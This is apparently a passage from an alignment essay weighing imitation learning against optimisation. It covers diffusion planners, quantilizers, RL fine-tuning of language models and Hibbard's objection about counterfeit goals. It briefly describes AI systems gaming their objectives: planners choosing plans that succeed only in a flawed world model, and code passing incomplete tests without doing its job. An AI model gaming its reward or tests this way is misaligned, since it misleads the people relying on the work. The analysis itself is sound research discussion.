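Erdil also argued that a system that copies human actions can be faster and cheaper than people, but will not find plans that no person would think of and will repeat human mistakes. Jenner and Treutlein add that developers have no examples of superhuman performance to imitate. The obvious alternative is to optimise a score, which means maximising again.

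Diffuser is a partial counterexample. After training only on straight paths, it joined pieces of them into V-shaped ones. In mazes, it learned from journeys between random places and still scored higher than a reference expert. On one task with a simulated hopping robot and data of mixed quality, Diffuser scored 93.6, compared with 18.1 for simple copying. A planner can therefore do better than the behaviour it learned from by selecting and combining the best parts. This may have a limit, since *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* notes that such planners tend to produce familiar plans rather than new combinations. The commenter who defended diffusion planners proposed training them on simulated experience from a world model, which would remove the dependence on human examples but add the world model's errors.

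A compromise called a quantilizer samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of the plans an imitator would produce. If it uses the top 1 percent, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was for the imitator, so a one-in-a-quadrillion disaster has a probability of at most one in ten trillion. Erdil objected that some dangerous plans are too common among people for this to help. For example, a person might well try to build an AI that maximises something.

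The leading language models now go through both kinds of training. Developers first train them to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or reward models prefer and solutions that pass automatic checks. Grace's argument fits the first stage best, and her critics' argument fits the second. However, reinforcement learning is much less extreme than searching every possible input for the highest score, because it changes the imitator step by step, often with a penalty for moving too far, and developers can correct the reward between rounds. Software tests also don't have a learned scorer's hidden bias toward noise, but a program may pass incomplete tests without doing its job.

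The robot experiments suggest that the amount of optimisation matters more than whether optimisation happens at all. MolmoAct2's critic was useful for small corrections but harmful when it chose among many candidates. We can't infer from such experiments how far we can optimise a language model's reward before it fails, but they are evidence against expecting either no problem or certain failure.

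### Would an agent want the counterfeit?

In 2003, Hibbard gave another reply to the mannequin example. He wrote that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never suggested "replacing her with a doll and a tape recording". An intelligent agent, he argued, connects simple rewards to a rich understanding of their causes, as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. On this view, an agent that values happy people would see that a plan to build mannequins contained no happy people and reject it. Likewise, people who love faces do not look for the pattern that would most excite the face-detecting circuits in their brains.

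This is a strong objection to the idea that any agent with a learned concept must try to maximise that concept's output. But Hibbard's proposal rewarded the machine for expressions of happiness, and he gave no reason why it would come to care about the people behind them, as he cared about his wife. Some people do seek counterfeits, as drug addiction shows. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, which could produce a system that cares about people, about its score or about something else that correlated with both during training.

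An agent can also choose a counterfeit by accident. The planners that exploited their world models compared many plans and sometimes chose one that succeeded only in the model's prediction. A machine whose goal really was to make Hibbard's wife happy could make the same mistake if it searched through enough plans.
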